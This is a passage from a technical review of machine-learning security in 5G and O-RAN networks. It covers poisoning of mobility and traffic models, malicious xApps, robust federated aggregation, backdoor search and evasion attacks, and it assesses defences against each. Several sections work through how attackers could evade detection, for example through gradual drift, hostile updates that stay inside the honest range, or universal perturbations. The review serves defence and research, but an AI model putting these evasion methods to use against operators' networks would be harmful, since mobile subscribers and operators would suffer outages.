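| O-Cloud | Provides the servers and cloud software | 72 | 0 |
| SMO | Manages the network and validates packages | 48 | 0 |
| Distributed unit | Processes radio signals in real time | 47 | 1 |
| Radio unit | Sends and receives at the antenna | 43 | 1 |
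| Central unit | Manages connections and carries user data | 34 | 1 |

The lack of studies on the O-Cloud and the SMO is worrying because the other defences depend on both. The SMO checks whether a package's signature is valid, and the O-Cloud keeps the programs apart. The R1 interface, which rApps use, also has no studies, although the threat report lists seven threats against it.

According to the review, one reason is that researchers can download an open-source near-real-time RIC and test it on a public testbed, whereas a realistic SMO or O-Cloud is expensive and difficult to reproduce. The review also suggests that academics prefer the newer, AI-driven parts of O-RAN. It recommends that they spend less time on further attacks against models and more on the basic infrastructure.

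These figures are a rough guide to where evidence is missing. The number of threats doesn't measure risk. The report lists only two for E2, which six studies have examined. The review covers only a selection of papers, so other studies of the O-Cloud may exist. Cloud companies have also tested similar technology outside mobile networks. A language model helped extract the findings. It found 51 of the 54 items that human annotators had recorded and 74 more, two of which the papers didn't support.

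Attackers can also get around access control by exploiting known software flaws. Of the 21 weaknesses that Villa and colleagues linked to O-RAN vulnerabilities, 11 concerned memory safety, such as writing beyond the end of a buffer, and only one was a missing authorisation check. An attacker can use a malformed message to exploit a memory-safety flaw and crash the RIC or, in some cases, run code on it. An attacker who gains access to the RIC's memory this way might not need a token for the shared store.

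### An attacker with a valid xApp

These controls work best against outsiders. If the operator enables them, TLS and IPsec stop an attacker on the network from altering policies, measurements or commands, except on parts of the fronthaul where the operator has left out MACsec. Signature validation rejects packages changed after the vendor signed them. An intruder who tampers with a running xApp must evade attestation or act before the next check. A cloud administrator can still read a model in memory unless a TEE protects it.

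A malicious vendor, or an intruder in an honest vendor's build system, is much harder to stop. In either case, the energy saver has a valid signature, authenticates with its own certificate, passes attestation and uses only the permissions it needs. Narrow permissions can keep it from changing the load balancer's data, but it can still switch off the stadium's cells during a match.

For that, the operator would need a limit that applies whatever commands the xApp sends. For example, the RIC could block any command to switch off a cell with more than 50 phones connected. It would have to get the number of phones directly from the base station, because an xApp that can write to the shared store could change the count there.

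## Resisting poisoned data and model updates

A cap on switch-off commands limits the damage after a model makes a bad decision. Operators can also act earlier, on the data and updates the model learns from. Researchers have little direct evidence of how well poisoning works in mobile networks, because operators rarely share their subscribers' movements or their trained models. The first two studies discussed here used simulated movements and public datasets instead.

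### Phones that jump between cells

In *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (2024), Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues attacked the kind of mobility forecast that an NWDAF might produce. They used an Ericsson simulator to generate five days of movement across the base stations of Airtel, an Indian operator. The three simulated groups of 10,000 phones moved like office workers, taxi drivers and street vendors. The researchers trained separate models for each group on the first four days and tested them on the fifth. A forecast counted as correct only if it gave both the right cell and roughly the right length of stay. Accuracy was 75.2% for office workers, 44.8% for taxi drivers and 37.6% for street vendors.

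The attacker in this study has no access to the core network and doesn't need to know how the model works. They clone SIM cards so that two phones share one subscriber identity, and leave the phones in different places. The phones take turns connecting, so the network records a single subscriber moving back and forth, although neither phone moves. Adding 100 such phones to the 10,000 office workers reduced overall accuracy from 75% to 40%.

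However, the 40% includes forecasts for the attacker's phones, which the model could hardly predict. Accuracy for the genuine office workers didn't change, because each forecast used only that subscriber's history. The cloned phones lowered the average so much because they changed cells constantly. In the largest version of the attack, 200 of them produced 142,560 records, more than the 110,811 from all 10,000 office workers.

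The attacker hopes that the operator will mistake the drop for a change in customers' habits and retrain the model on the new data. Al Atiiq and colleagues expect retraining to make forecasts worse for genuine customers, but left it to future work. Their experiment shows that a few phones can flood the training data, but it does not measure how much training on that data would harm a model.

They also tried an attack similar to the Friday-evening convoy, in which the attacker carries a set of phones along a route. It had little effect on accuracy, and even raised it slightly for taxi drivers, probably because the carried phones were easier to predict than taxis. But accuracy is a poor measure of the convoy's success. The attacker behind the convoy wants the model to predict a crowd at the business park, so a model that predicts the convoy correctly has learned what the attacker intended.

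### Retraining on altered traffic

Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Networks*, retrained a model on poisoned data. The model was meant to help with network slicing, which divides a network's resources among groups of services. It sorted traffic records into active use, such as browsing, and passive use, such as automatic update checks, so that the operator could give active users a better slice. The records came from CTU13, a public collection of real internet traffic not recorded on a 5G network. Before the attack, the model classified 99% of the records correctly.

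The attacker owned six devices, about 5% of those in the data, and made them send extra packets or add junk to existing ones. The attacker could guess that the model used packet and byte counts, but couldn't see the model, its training data or its output. The researchers replaced between 25% and 90% of the six devices' training records with altered ones, retrained the model and tested it on unaltered data. Performance began to decline across the whole network once they replaced half of the six devices' records, or roughly 2.5% of the training data.

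They also tested defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's output probabilities. It slightly improved accuracy when there was no attack but didn't stop the poisoning, probably because the first model had already learned from the altered records and passed its mistakes on to the second.

In another experiment, a model predicted the quality of a phone's radio channel from the phone's last 30 reports, sent one per second, and learned from each new report as it arrived. The attacker's phone sent one false report a minute for ten minutes, or 10 out of about 600. False reports giving the worst possible channel quality increased the accumulated error much more than reports that were only slightly wrong.

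A false report stays in the 30-second history for 30 predictions, so with one false report a minute, half of all predictions used a corrupted history. The experiment doesn't separate this temporary effect from any lasting change to the model's parameters. It does point to a practical problem with continuous learning, which leaves no time to inspect the data before the model learns from it.

### Checking data before training

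The simplest defence is to remove unusual records. Al Atiiq and colleagues used k-means clustering, which sorts records by similarity into a chosen number of groups. With two groups, it separated the cloned phones from the genuine ones. The cloned phones stayed in each cell for the same length of time, while the genuine phones' stays varied.

An attacker could vary the stays too, but the researchers say this would involve a trade-off, because shorter stays produce more records and so lower the accuracy faster. K-means set to find two groups returns two even when there is no attack, so the operator still has to work out whether either group is hostile.

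Another kind of filter compares new data with recent data. Suppose 100 phones normally visit the business park on a Friday evening, and the operator rejects any count more than 20% above the average of the previous four Fridays. The filter would reject a convoy of 400 phones. But if an attacker increased the total by 7% a week, every count would pass, because the false visitors would also raise the average. After 24 weeks the count would be 100 × 1.07²⁴, or about 507, and the model would predict a crowd about five times the real one.

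The operator could compare new counts with a fixed baseline from a period it trusts. The attacker could then never go above 120. But if a new office opened at the business park, the filter would also reject the higher counts caused by its employees until someone updated the baseline.

**Cross-checking** compares independent sources, such as the AMF's location records and the navigation company's trips. The operator could also check how much data the phones use, since 400 phones using no data at a business park are unlikely to belong to 400 people. A patient attacker could evade these checks by adding phones a few at a time and giving each one a home cell, a daily commute and normal data use. After some months, the phones would look like those of ordinary customers in every source. Cross-checking therefore makes the attack harder than inventing trips in an app, but not impossible.

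**Limiting each source's influence** would have worked well against the cloned phones. The office workers produced about 11 records each, while each pair of cloned phones produced more than 1,400. If the operator had counted at most 11 records per subscriber, 100 cloned phones sharing 50 identities would have contributed 550 records, or 0.5% of the total. But street vendors averaged 61 records, and a cap high enough for them would have let the same phones contribute 2.7% of the office workers' data.

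A cap is much less effective against an attack on one place. If 400 hijacked phones join 100 genuine visitors at the business park, each within its limit, they still supply 80% of the evidence about that place at that time. The attacker can collect the phones slowly. The attack would barely change section-wide averages.

**Drift monitoring** looks for gradual changes in the data or in the model's accuracy. One common method adds up small deviations over time, so that a slow increase eventually raises an alarm. If *x*ₜ is the count in week *t*, μ is the normal count and *k* is the deviation that the operator tolerates, the running total is

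*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − μ − *k*),

and the operator investigates when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold. With μ = 100, *k* = 10 and a threshold of 50, the attacker who adds 7% a week triggers the alarm in week 5, when the total reaches 68. The filter based on recent averages would never have caught this attacker. To avoid the alarm indefinitely, the attacker has to keep the excess at 10 phones or fewer, which is hardly a crowd. But as with the fixed baseline, this works only if μ doesn't follow the attacker's data upwards, and a new office would set off the alarm too.

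An operator that responds to a drift alarm by automatically retraining on the newest data does what the attacker in Al Atiiq and colleagues' study wants. It would be safer to set the new data aside until someone has investigated the change.

Before replacing a model, the operator can also compare the old and new versions on records it has checked and kept separate. This would probably have exposed the poisoned traffic classifier, since Apruzzese and colleagues measured the damage on untouched data. It is less likely to expose the convoy, because the checked records may include only a few Friday evenings at the business park. The records also go out of date, and they may already contain data from an attacker who has been active long enough.

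### Combining updates when a client may be hostile

In federated learning, the server can examine only the clients' updates, not their training records. The main defence is to replace the average of those updates with a calculation that extreme values affect less.

Suppose five NWDAFs return 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 10 for one parameter, and the last is hostile. If all five count equally, the mean is 14/5 = 2.8, far from anything the honest clients sent. There are several alternatives:

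- The **median** is the middle value after sorting. Here it is 1.0. The server calculates it separately for each parameter.
- The **trimmed mean** discards the *b* lowest and *b* highest values and averages the rest. If the sorted values are *w*₍₁₎ to *w*₍ₙ₎, it is (*w*₍b₊₁₎ + … + *w*₍ₙ₋b₎)/(*n* − 2*b*). With *b* = 1, the server drops 0.9 and 10 and gets (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1)/3 = 1.03.
- **Krum** picks the single update that is closest to its neighbours. It looks at all the parameters together, which matters when an update is unusual as a whole but not in any one value.

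For Krum, the server first decides how many hostile clients, *f*, it wants to withstand. It then gives each client *i* a score,

*s*(*i*) = Σ ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖²,

where the sum covers the *n* − *f* − 2 updates *w*ⱼ closest to *w*ᵢ. The lowest score wins. With *n* = 5 and *f* = 1, each score covers two neighbours. An update of 1.0 has another 1.0 at distance 0 and a 0.9 or 1.1 at distance 0.1, so it scores 0² + 0.1² = 0.01. The hostile update scores 8.9² + 9² = 160.21. Krum therefore returns 1.0.

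These methods fail when too many clients are hostile:

| Updates | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean (*b* = 1) | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 10 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.0 (*f* = 1) |
| 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 10, 10 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 4.03 | 10 (*f* = 2) |
| 1.0, 1.1, 10, 10, 10 | 6.42 | 10 | 7.03 | 10 (*f* = 2) |

If three of five clients are hostile, the middle value comes from a hostile client. The server cannot fix this using only the updates, because it cannot tell from them that most are malicious. It would need other evidence, such as its own data.

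Krum already fails in the second row, where two clients are hostile. With *f* = 2, each score covers 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 neighbour. The two hostile clients sent identical updates, so each is the other's nearest neighbour and both score 0. The honest clients' updates differ slightly, as expected, so they score 0.01.

Krum's guarantee therefore requires *n* ≥ 2*f* + 3. With that many clients, each score covers at least *f* + 1 neighbours. At most *f* − 1 of a hostile client's neighbours can also be hostile, so its score must include its distance from at least two honest updates. Krum needs at least five clients to withstand one hostile client and seven to withstand two.

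### Operators with only a few NWDAFs

In the running example, the northern NWDAF has only two clients, so the median of their updates is the same as the mean, and trimming leaves nothing to average. Krum would need at least five clients to withstand one hostile client. If the northern NWDAF also trained on its own data, the median of the three updates could withstand one hostile client, but Krum still couldn't.

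An operator with 50 clients can set *f* as high as 23, which is a comfortable margin only if an intruder has to break into the clients one by one. If two vendors supplied 25 NWDAFs each, a single compromised software release from one of them could produce 25 hostile clients. The interoperability indicators that determine which clients may train together don't prevent this, and every client in a group from a single vendor could be hostile.

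Clipping is more useful for a small operator because it doesn't depend on a majority. The server limits how far each client can move from the previous global model. If a client's change is Δ and the limit is *c*, the server replaces Δ with

Δ · min(1, *c*/‖Δ‖).

Suppose the previous value was 1.0, the southern NWDAF returns 1.0 and the eastern one returns 10. The ordinary average would be 5.5. With a limit of *c* = 0.2, the server reduces the eastern change from 9 to 0.2, and the average is 1.1. An intruder can still push the model by 0.1 every round, so clipping slows the attack but doesn't stop it. The southern NWDAF will partly pull the model back when it trains on its own data. A lower limit gives more protection, but honest clients then need more rounds to change the model.

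The limit must also apply to the result after weighting, or a client could get around it by exaggerating how many trips it trained on. The server can give all clients equal weight, as in the calculations above, but then a region with few customers affects the model as much as one with millions. A maximum weight for each client would be a compromise.

The northern NWDAF could also test each update on its own trips before including it. If the eastern update makes forecasts for the north much worse, something may be wrong with the update, or the east may just differ from the north.

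### Honest regions that look hostile

Robust aggregation assumes that honest clients send broadly similar updates. Updates from different mobile network regions often differ, for example when a coastal district fills up in August while a business district empties. The median or Krum may then discard the coastal update every round, leaving a model that predicts coastal traffic poorly. Krum discards the most because it keeps only one client's update each round.

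Differences between honest clients' updates also make a hostile update harder to detect. Suppose four honest clients return 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. If a hostile fifth client sends 1.1, the median stays at 1.0. If the honest values are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 instead, their average is still 1.0, but a hostile 1.6 moves the median to 1.2. An honest client sent the same value, so the server has no good reason to reject the hostile one. An attacker can repeat this each round with values that stay inside the honest range.

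The operator could reduce the problem by grouping similar regions and combining updates within each group. But each group would then have fewer clients, and robust aggregation needs many.

Privacy protection causes another conflict because secure aggregation hides clients' individual updates and lets the server learn only the total. In the five-client example, the server would see only 14, so it couldn't calculate a median or find the client that sent 10. In *A Survey On Security and Privacy Aspects and Solutions for Federated Learning*, Erdal, Karakoç and Özdemir call achieving both security and privacy the main challenge. They found several methods that attempt this but judged them often hard to use in practice.

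Some of the mobile network proposals they review use a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite. A 2020 design by Liu and others uses one to keep malicious participants out of training. This helps control who is admitted, and a permanent record of updates would also help an investigation. But a blockchain wouldn't stop an intruder in an NWDAF that the operator had already admitted.

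None of these aggregation methods can easily be applied to vertical training. When the northern NWDAF trains with the navigation company, only the company has the route searches, so there are no comparable updates to take a median of. The operator could train a second model without the company's contribution and compare the forecasts, but a large difference might mean either that the company's data is false or that it is valuable, as the operator had hoped.

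### Searching for backdoors

A backdoor can survive both kinds of defence, because the attacker may need only a few poisoned records or a small change to the parameters. Detection methods therefore examine the finished model.

Some methods examine the model's internal activity, since inputs with the trigger may activate different parts of it from ordinary inputs. This requires access to the model's parameters and, usually, to clean data. Neural Cleanse instead tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible output, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that output for almost any input. If one output needs a much smaller change than the others, that change may be a trigger.

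Much of this research uses images, where the trigger is often a small patch. A trigger in mobility data can be a sequence of cells, which is harder to search for. With 50 cells and six neighbours per cell, there are 50 × 6³ = 10,800 possible routes through four cells, and an operator could test them all, but there are about 504 million routes through ten cells. Adding times of day or lengths of stay would multiply the number again.

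*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searched for triggers of this kind in a simulated O-RAN network. The model under attack controlled which cells served the phones and how much power the base stations used. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and is rewarded for good results. The backdoor made it perform badly after an adversary carried out a particular sequence of actions.

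The method doesn't need to see inside the model. It runs the model in a simulator and tries out sequences of hostile actions, concentrating on those that reduce the model's reward the most. It then replays the most promising sequences to confirm that they set off the backdoor. The researchers compared it with PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a second model to find triggers. The table gives the average share of runs that found at least one working trigger, with up to 1,000 simulated episodes per run:

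| How readily the backdoor responds to its trigger | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost every time | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Sometimes | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Rarely | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

The new method's advantage is largest for backdoors that rarely respond, which ordinary tests are also most likely to miss. It found no triggers in models without a backdoor, but it missed the rarely responding backdoors in about a quarter of runs. Chen and colleagues suggest repeating the search from different random starting points. If the misses were independent, all three of three runs would miss such a backdoor only about 2% of the time, but a trigger that is hard to find once will probably be hard to find again.

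Once the method has found a trigger, it can also protect the model in operation. When someone's actions start to resemble the trigger, it simulates several alternatives and uses the best one instead of the model's decision. This brought the average data rate back to at least 11.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.1 for a clean model. Each intervention took about 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card, which is fast enough for most xApps but not for those that must act within 10 milliseconds. The method also doesn't protect against triggers that the search has missed.

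The results also depend on the simulator, which would need to reproduce the operator's own network well enough for the trigger to work in simulation. A backdoor tied to a real condition that the simulator leaves out, such as a particular phone model's signalling, would stay hidden. The experiment tested a controller trained by a third party, so it doesn't show how well the method would find a backdoor that a hostile client added during federated learning.

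### What 3GPP requires against poisoning

3GPP explicitly considered poisoning in the radio network. In October 2022, Ericsson's *New Key issue on the robustness of the RAN AI/ML framework* (2022) proposed adding poisoning to a Release 18 study, TR 33.877. The November draft of that study, 3GPP's *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022), lists it as key issue 2.

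The draft covers models that save energy by switching off cells, balance load between cells and improve handovers. According to the draft, these models learn from data supplied by phones and base stations, some of which an attacker may control. Poisoned data could therefore affect the network's energy use, load balancing and handovers, and might cause outages.

However, the draft lists "N/A" under potential security requirements. A note explains that countermeasures are "left to the implementation" because the effect of poisoning depends on the learning algorithm, and several algorithms may suit the same use case. 3GPP's *Presentation of Report to TSG* (2023), a draft cover sheet for version 0.6.0, listed no outstanding or contentious issues when the working group prepared to submit the report for approval. 3GPP placed the report under change control on 20 June 2023.

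The draft also suggests that attackers wouldn't know which algorithm the network used and might have no way of telling whether the attack was succeeding. The attacker in Apruzzese and colleagues' study had roughly these limits and still degraded a model with six devices. Knowing so little makes it harder to cause one particular result, but an attacker who only wants to make the network perform worse can do so without feedback.

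Some defences do depend on the algorithm. A median of model updates makes no sense for a model that one NWDAF trains alone, and a filter for cell histories won't work on channel measurements. Other measures depend much less on the algorithm. 3GPP could require an NWDAF to log which source supplied each training record, limit how much any one source can contribute, and keep the previous model until the new one has passed a test on separate data. Vendors could still choose their own algorithms and thresholds.

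The core network specifications go slightly further, because they permit an NWDAF to delete data from abnormally behaving devices and retrain. The November draft of the radio study contains no comparable measure. Deleting data helps only if the NWDAF detects that the devices are abnormal, and a patient attacker designs phones to look normal. O-RAN's security group lists preventing data poisoning among its mandatory controls, but vendors still have to decide what counts as prevention.

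3GPP has since returned to the security of learning in the core with a Release 20 study, *Study on Security for Core Network Enhanced Support for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). In August 2025 the study was at version 0.0.0, the number 3GPP also gave to the bare outline of TR 33.877. In the meantime, vendors can turn to two ETSI reports for guidance. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) has a section on poisoning in its chapter on attacks during training, and *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) covers telecom specifically. Both are technical reports, so an operator that wants any of these defences has to write them into its vendor contracts.

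## Resisting deceptive inputs to deployed models

Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a trained model. They don't change the training data or the model file, so the defences against poisoned data and stolen or replaced models don't detect them.

### Why small changes can have large effects

Suppose a simple model looks for a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out other signals. Its input is a spectrogram, a picture of how strong the signal is at each frequency over time, with 128 × 128 = 16,384 values. The model multiplies each value by a weight and reports a jammer if the total is above zero:

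total = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

An attacker who knows the weights can lower each value that has a positive weight by a small amount ε and raise each value that has a negative weight by the same amount, so that every change pushes the total down. If all 16,384 weights have a size of 0.01 and ε is 0.01, the total falls by 16,384 × 0.0001 = 1.64. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the total by about √16,384 × 0.0001 = 0.0128, which is 128 times less.

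For small changes to its input, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient of the network's output. An attacker who can't see the network can train a substitute on examples of its inputs and outputs and calculate the substitute's gradient instead.

Zolotukhin, Miraghaie and colleagues (2022), in *On Assessing Vulnerabilities of the 5G Networks to Adversarial Examples*, compared crafted changes with random noise on eight models for the radio link. They tried nine attacks that use full knowledge of the model and seven that use only its outputs. The table gives the results of the most damaging attack of each kind when the change was 10% as strong as the input signal, calculated from the relative losses they report:

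| Task of the model | Measure | No attack | Random noise | Full knowledge | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise how a signal encodes data (modulation) | Accuracy | 55.2% | 53.6% | 2.1% | 19.3% |
| Estimate how the signal changes on its way | Share of the best data rate | 99.0% | 99.0% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| Choose an antenna beam from a few measured beams | Share of the best data rate | 98.2% | 98.2% | 91.4% | 93.7% |
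| Choose a beam from lower-frequency signals | Share of the best data rate | 87.0% | 86.3% | 32.1% | 44.7% |
| Correct errors, convolutional code | Wrong bits | 4.1% | 4.3% | 14.9% | 9.0% |
| Correct errors, LDPC code | Wrong bits | 7.8% | 8.1% | 16.2% | 13.7% |
| Correct errors, polar code | Wrong bits | 10.9% | 11.1% | 16.4% | 11.4% |
| Detect jamming | Accuracy | 100% | 92.2% | 40.9% | 40.9% |

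The damage depends heavily on the model's task. The same relative change that ruined modulation recognition lowered the channel estimator's data rate by about 4%. Crafting the change also gives an attacker less advantage over random noise as the change gets larger. Random noise as strong as the signal was enough to cut modulation recognition accuracy to about 14%, so an attacker with that much power could jam the link instead.

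These attacks changed the models' inputs directly, which an outsider normally can't do. Zolotukhin and colleagues point out that an attacker's antenna doesn't receive the same signal as the base station's, that the model's output stays inside the network, and that the attacker can only add transmissions to those already in the air. They conclude that an outsider's best chance is a single pattern that works on almost any input.

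### What a device can change from outside

Apruzzese and colleagues, whose poisoning experiments used six ordinary devices, gave the attacker the same limits for evasion. The researchers rebuilt six proposed 5G applications from public datasets and altered only data that a phone could influence:

| Task of the model | What the attacker changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate active from passive traffic | Junk data added to packets | Slight for three devices, strong for the other three |
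| Predict channel quality from other measurements | Reported signal strength, or packet and byte counts | Large loss of accuracy from false signal strength, none from packets or bytes alone |
| Predict channel quality from earlier reports | One false report a minute | Larger accumulated error |
| Recognise modulation | Noise in 25 to 100 of 256 measurements | Both tested models failed when the noise was strong |
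| Divide transmission power among 20 phones | The reported position of one phone | Other phones in its cell lost 3% to 20% of their spectral efficiency |
| Choose a network slice | The time of the connection | None |

Spectral efficiency is the amount of data a link carries for a given amount of radio spectrum. In the power experiment, the attacker's own phone gained about 3% in spectral efficiency by reporting that it was farther from the base station than it was. An earlier attack on the same model reduced spectral efficiency by up to 60%, but its attacker knew the model fully and could move all 20 phones.

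The power model calculated a suitable allocation for the positions it received, but one of those positions was false. Making the model less sensitive to small changes wouldn't help, because a phone that really had moved would need the different allocation. The operator would have to verify the position instead. Apruzzese and colleagues warn that such checks are expensive, that attackers can defeat some of them, and that the delay could cancel out the benefit of using machine learning.

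The slice model resisted every attempt because its decisive inputs, such as the delay a service can tolerate, come from the network. The attacker could choose only the day and hour of a connection. This protection adds no overhead at run time, but an intruder inside the network could still change the decisive inputs.

Several of the datasets were synthetic, and real networks may process their data differently. Even so, the operators the researchers interviewed considered the attacks feasible.

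### Altering stored measurements

A malicious xApp that can write to the RIC's shared store has much more freedom to alter values, because it doesn't need a phone or transmitter to produce them.

*System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (Chiejina, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a small network with a real radio link, a phone, a base station and a jammer. An xApp checked the phone's signal for interference. If it found any, the base station adapted its coding to the conditions. Otherwise, the base station used the fastest coding it could. One version of the xApp read spectrograms. The other read four performance measurements, such as data rate and share of failed blocks, from each of 15 moments (60 numbers in total).

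The malicious xApp used knowledge of the victim's model to alter the stored data so that a jammed signal looked normal. Changes of up to 0.1 reduced the model's accuracy from 98% to 0% on spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% on performance measurements. The phone's data rate dropped because the base station kept using fast coding on a jammed link. Chiejina and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell further on spectrograms because they have more values to alter, which agrees with the calculation for the simple model above.

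An attack that calculates its change in one step did slightly more damage to the network than a stronger five-step attack, probably because it reached the newest data sooner.

In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) studied the harder case, in which the attacker does not know the model. Their malicious xApp observed the interference xApp's inputs and decisions and used them to train substitute models. The best substitute, a standard image-recognition network called DenseNet, matched the interference xApp's decisions on 99.6% of inputs.

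But calculating a separate change for each spectrogram on this substitute model took about four seconds, so the attack would have missed 87.5% of the spectrograms. A smaller substitute needed 1.4 seconds and would have missed 64.5%. The researchers therefore prepared one universal pattern in advance and added it to every spectrogram. Adding it takes almost no time.

The universal pattern needed a larger change to succeed. With the change limited to 0.1, the victim still classified 98.8% of the spectrograms correctly when the pattern came from DenseNet. Its accuracy fell to 74.5% at 0.3 and 37.3% at 0.5. An attacker who lacks the model can succeed, but has to make changes that an input check is more likely to detect.

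The slower rApps leave an attacker more time. Gajjar and colleagues also attacked an rApp that saves power by switching cells on and off based on how busy they and their neighbours are. They trained the rApp on 40 days of data from a city's mobile network. With a limit of 0.5, the best universal pattern prepared on a substitute model produced the decision the attacker wanted in 68.8% of attempts and some wrong decision in 90.0%. With full knowledge of the model, these figures rose to 78.6% and 95.3%. In a network emulator, the attack switched off two of six extra-capacity cells at a busy time. Their users moved to the remaining cells, and the data rate fell sharply.

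Both O-RAN attacks need write access to the victim's inputs. If the platform gave the malicious xApp read-only access to measurements, it could still train a substitute model but couldn't insert the pattern in the store. But Gajjar and colleagues warn that a company that receives live radio analytics from the operator could train a substitute on them and use it to design deceptive radio signals.

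### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training is the most direct way to harden a model. It includes the attacker in the training by looking for the parameters θ that give the smallest error under the worst permitted change:

min over θ of the average of [max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)]

Here *x* is a training input, *y* is the correct answer and *L* is the model's error. *S* is the set of changes the defender expects an attacker to be able to make. For each input, the inner step searches *S* for the change δ that causes the largest error. The outer step then adjusts θ to reduce that error, and the two steps alternate until training ends. The search is approximate for a neural network, so a low error during training doesn't prove that no other change in *S* would cause a larger one.

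*S* determines which changes the model learns to resist. For images, *S* usually contains every change that alters no pixel's value by more than ε. A phone can't alter its network records so freely. It can raise its byte count by sending more data, but it can't send a negative number of packets, and sending extra packets also changes the average time between packets. If *S* ignores these limits, training may use some of the model's capacity on impossible attacks, but if *S* is too narrow, it omits some realistic ones.

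Apruzzese and colleagues tested adversarial training on the channel-quality model that false signal strengths had made less accurate. It protected the model against all the attacks they tried and reduced its performance on normal inputs by only about 1%. But they trained the model on the same kinds of changes they later used to attack it, and an attacker who knew this could have looked for a different kind.

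Chiejina and colleagues got much worse results. Adversarial training barely helped the spectrogram model and only partly helped the other. However, they trained only on changes of size 0.02 and attacked with changes of up to 0.1, so this was a rather weak version of the defence.

Gajjar and colleagues applied changes of seven sizes, from 0.02 to 0.5, to 1,500 original spectrograms, producing a training set of 12,000. Training on this set gave the interference xApp the best protection in their tests, but the attack still succeeded when the change was large enough. The tests also favoured the defence, because the researchers generated its training examples on the same type of substitute model as the attacker's.

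Robust training may have only a modest benefit against physical attacks. In *Enhancing O-RAN Security*, Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues (2024) attacked an xApp that decides which cell each phone should use. Bounded noise, including noise sent over the air, cut the coverage rate (the data rate that all but the worst-served 5% of users exceed) by up to 50%. Robust training against jamming-based attacks improved the coverage rate by 15% compared with no defence. If both figures applied to the same attack, the rate would recover from 50% of its normal value to 57.5%.

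### Smoothing a model's answers

Defensive distillation, which didn't stop poisoning, might work better against evasion because it gives the attacker less information about which direction to push. The second model, called the student, learns from the probabilities that the first model, the teacher, gives to each answer, as well as from the correct answers. A number called the temperature, *T*, controls how far the probabilities spread. For two answers with scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, the probability of the first is

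*p*₁ = e^(*z*₁/*T*) / (e^(*z*₁/*T*) + e^(*z*₂/*T*)).

If the scores for "jammer" and "no jammer" are 4 and 0, the teacher gives a jammer a probability of 98% at *T* = 1 but only 60% at *T* = 10. From the 60% figure, the student learns how close the decision was as well as which class the teacher favored. The operator deploys only the student, at *T* = 1. The student's output should then change less abruptly around normal inputs, giving the attacker a weaker gradient to follow.

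Distillation was the better of the two defences in Chiejina and colleagues' tests. Under attack, the distilled models correctly classified 96% of the spectrograms and 98.3% of the performance measurements, close to the results without an attack. Chiejina and colleagues don't say whether they recalculated the attack for the distilled models. If they reused input changes prepared for the original models, the test showed only that those changes no longer worked.

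Two other studies support this caution. Distillation didn't stop Apruzzese and colleagues' evasion attacks on the traffic classifier. Gajjar and colleagues found that it only slightly increased the size of the change their attack needed. They attribute this to the attack's substitute model, which copied the defended model's decisions. A substitute has its own gradient, so hiding the defended model's gradient does little to stop the attack.

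They measured the size of a change as the average distance between the original and altered spectrograms. Distillation forced the attacker to increase this distance by 0.05, and adversarial training by 0.16. In *Black Box Evasion Attacks on Data Driven Open RAN Apps* (July 2026), Khoja still wrote that the attack could bypass both defences with a larger change. However, larger changes are easier for a separate check to detect.

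### Checking and cleaning inputs

One way to check inputs is to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns to do this on normal data, so it should reconstruct normal records well and unusual ones badly. If *g*(*x*) is the reconstruction of a record *x*, the system raises an alarm when

‖*x* − *g*(*x*)‖ > τ,

where τ is a threshold. A low threshold catches smaller attacks but raises more false alarms.

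In traffic steering, an xApp moves phones between cells. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a malicious cell falsifies its performance reports to attract more than its fair share of phones. The paper's detector uses an autoencoder that learns how reports from across the network normally relate to one another. For example, a cell that reports good conditions while its neighbours' reports suggest congestion might stand out, even if its own figures look plausible.

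The context makes evasion harder, but an attacker who knows about the detector could train substitutes for both the detector and the model, then look for an input change that fools both. Alimohammadi and colleagues report high detection rates for their measurement check, but those rates don't show how well it would work against such an attacker.

The platform could catch changes made in the shared store by checking the data again when the victim reads it. It could also attach a keyed check value to each measurement on arrival, which would expose any later alteration by an xApp without the key. This would stop the stored-data attacks even if the attacker knew how the defense worked, but it would not stop false reports from a phone or cell.

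Cleaning changes the input instead of rejecting it. The operator can round values, average several reports or remove details that the model doesn't need. If the load balancer averages the last five reports from a cell, a single false report has a fifth of its original effect, but a real surge in traffic also takes five reports to show fully. An attacker who knows about the averaging can keep sending false reports.

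Removing an input altogether is more drastic. Apruzzese and colleagues retrained their channel-quality model without the measurements that the attacker had changed, which stopped every attack and reduced performance by at most about 1%. This defense would also work against an attacker who knew about it, as long as the attacker couldn't influence the remaining inputs. However, choosing the right inputs to remove is difficult, and some models have few to spare. For example, a mobility forecast would not be much use without movement data.

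### Combining several models

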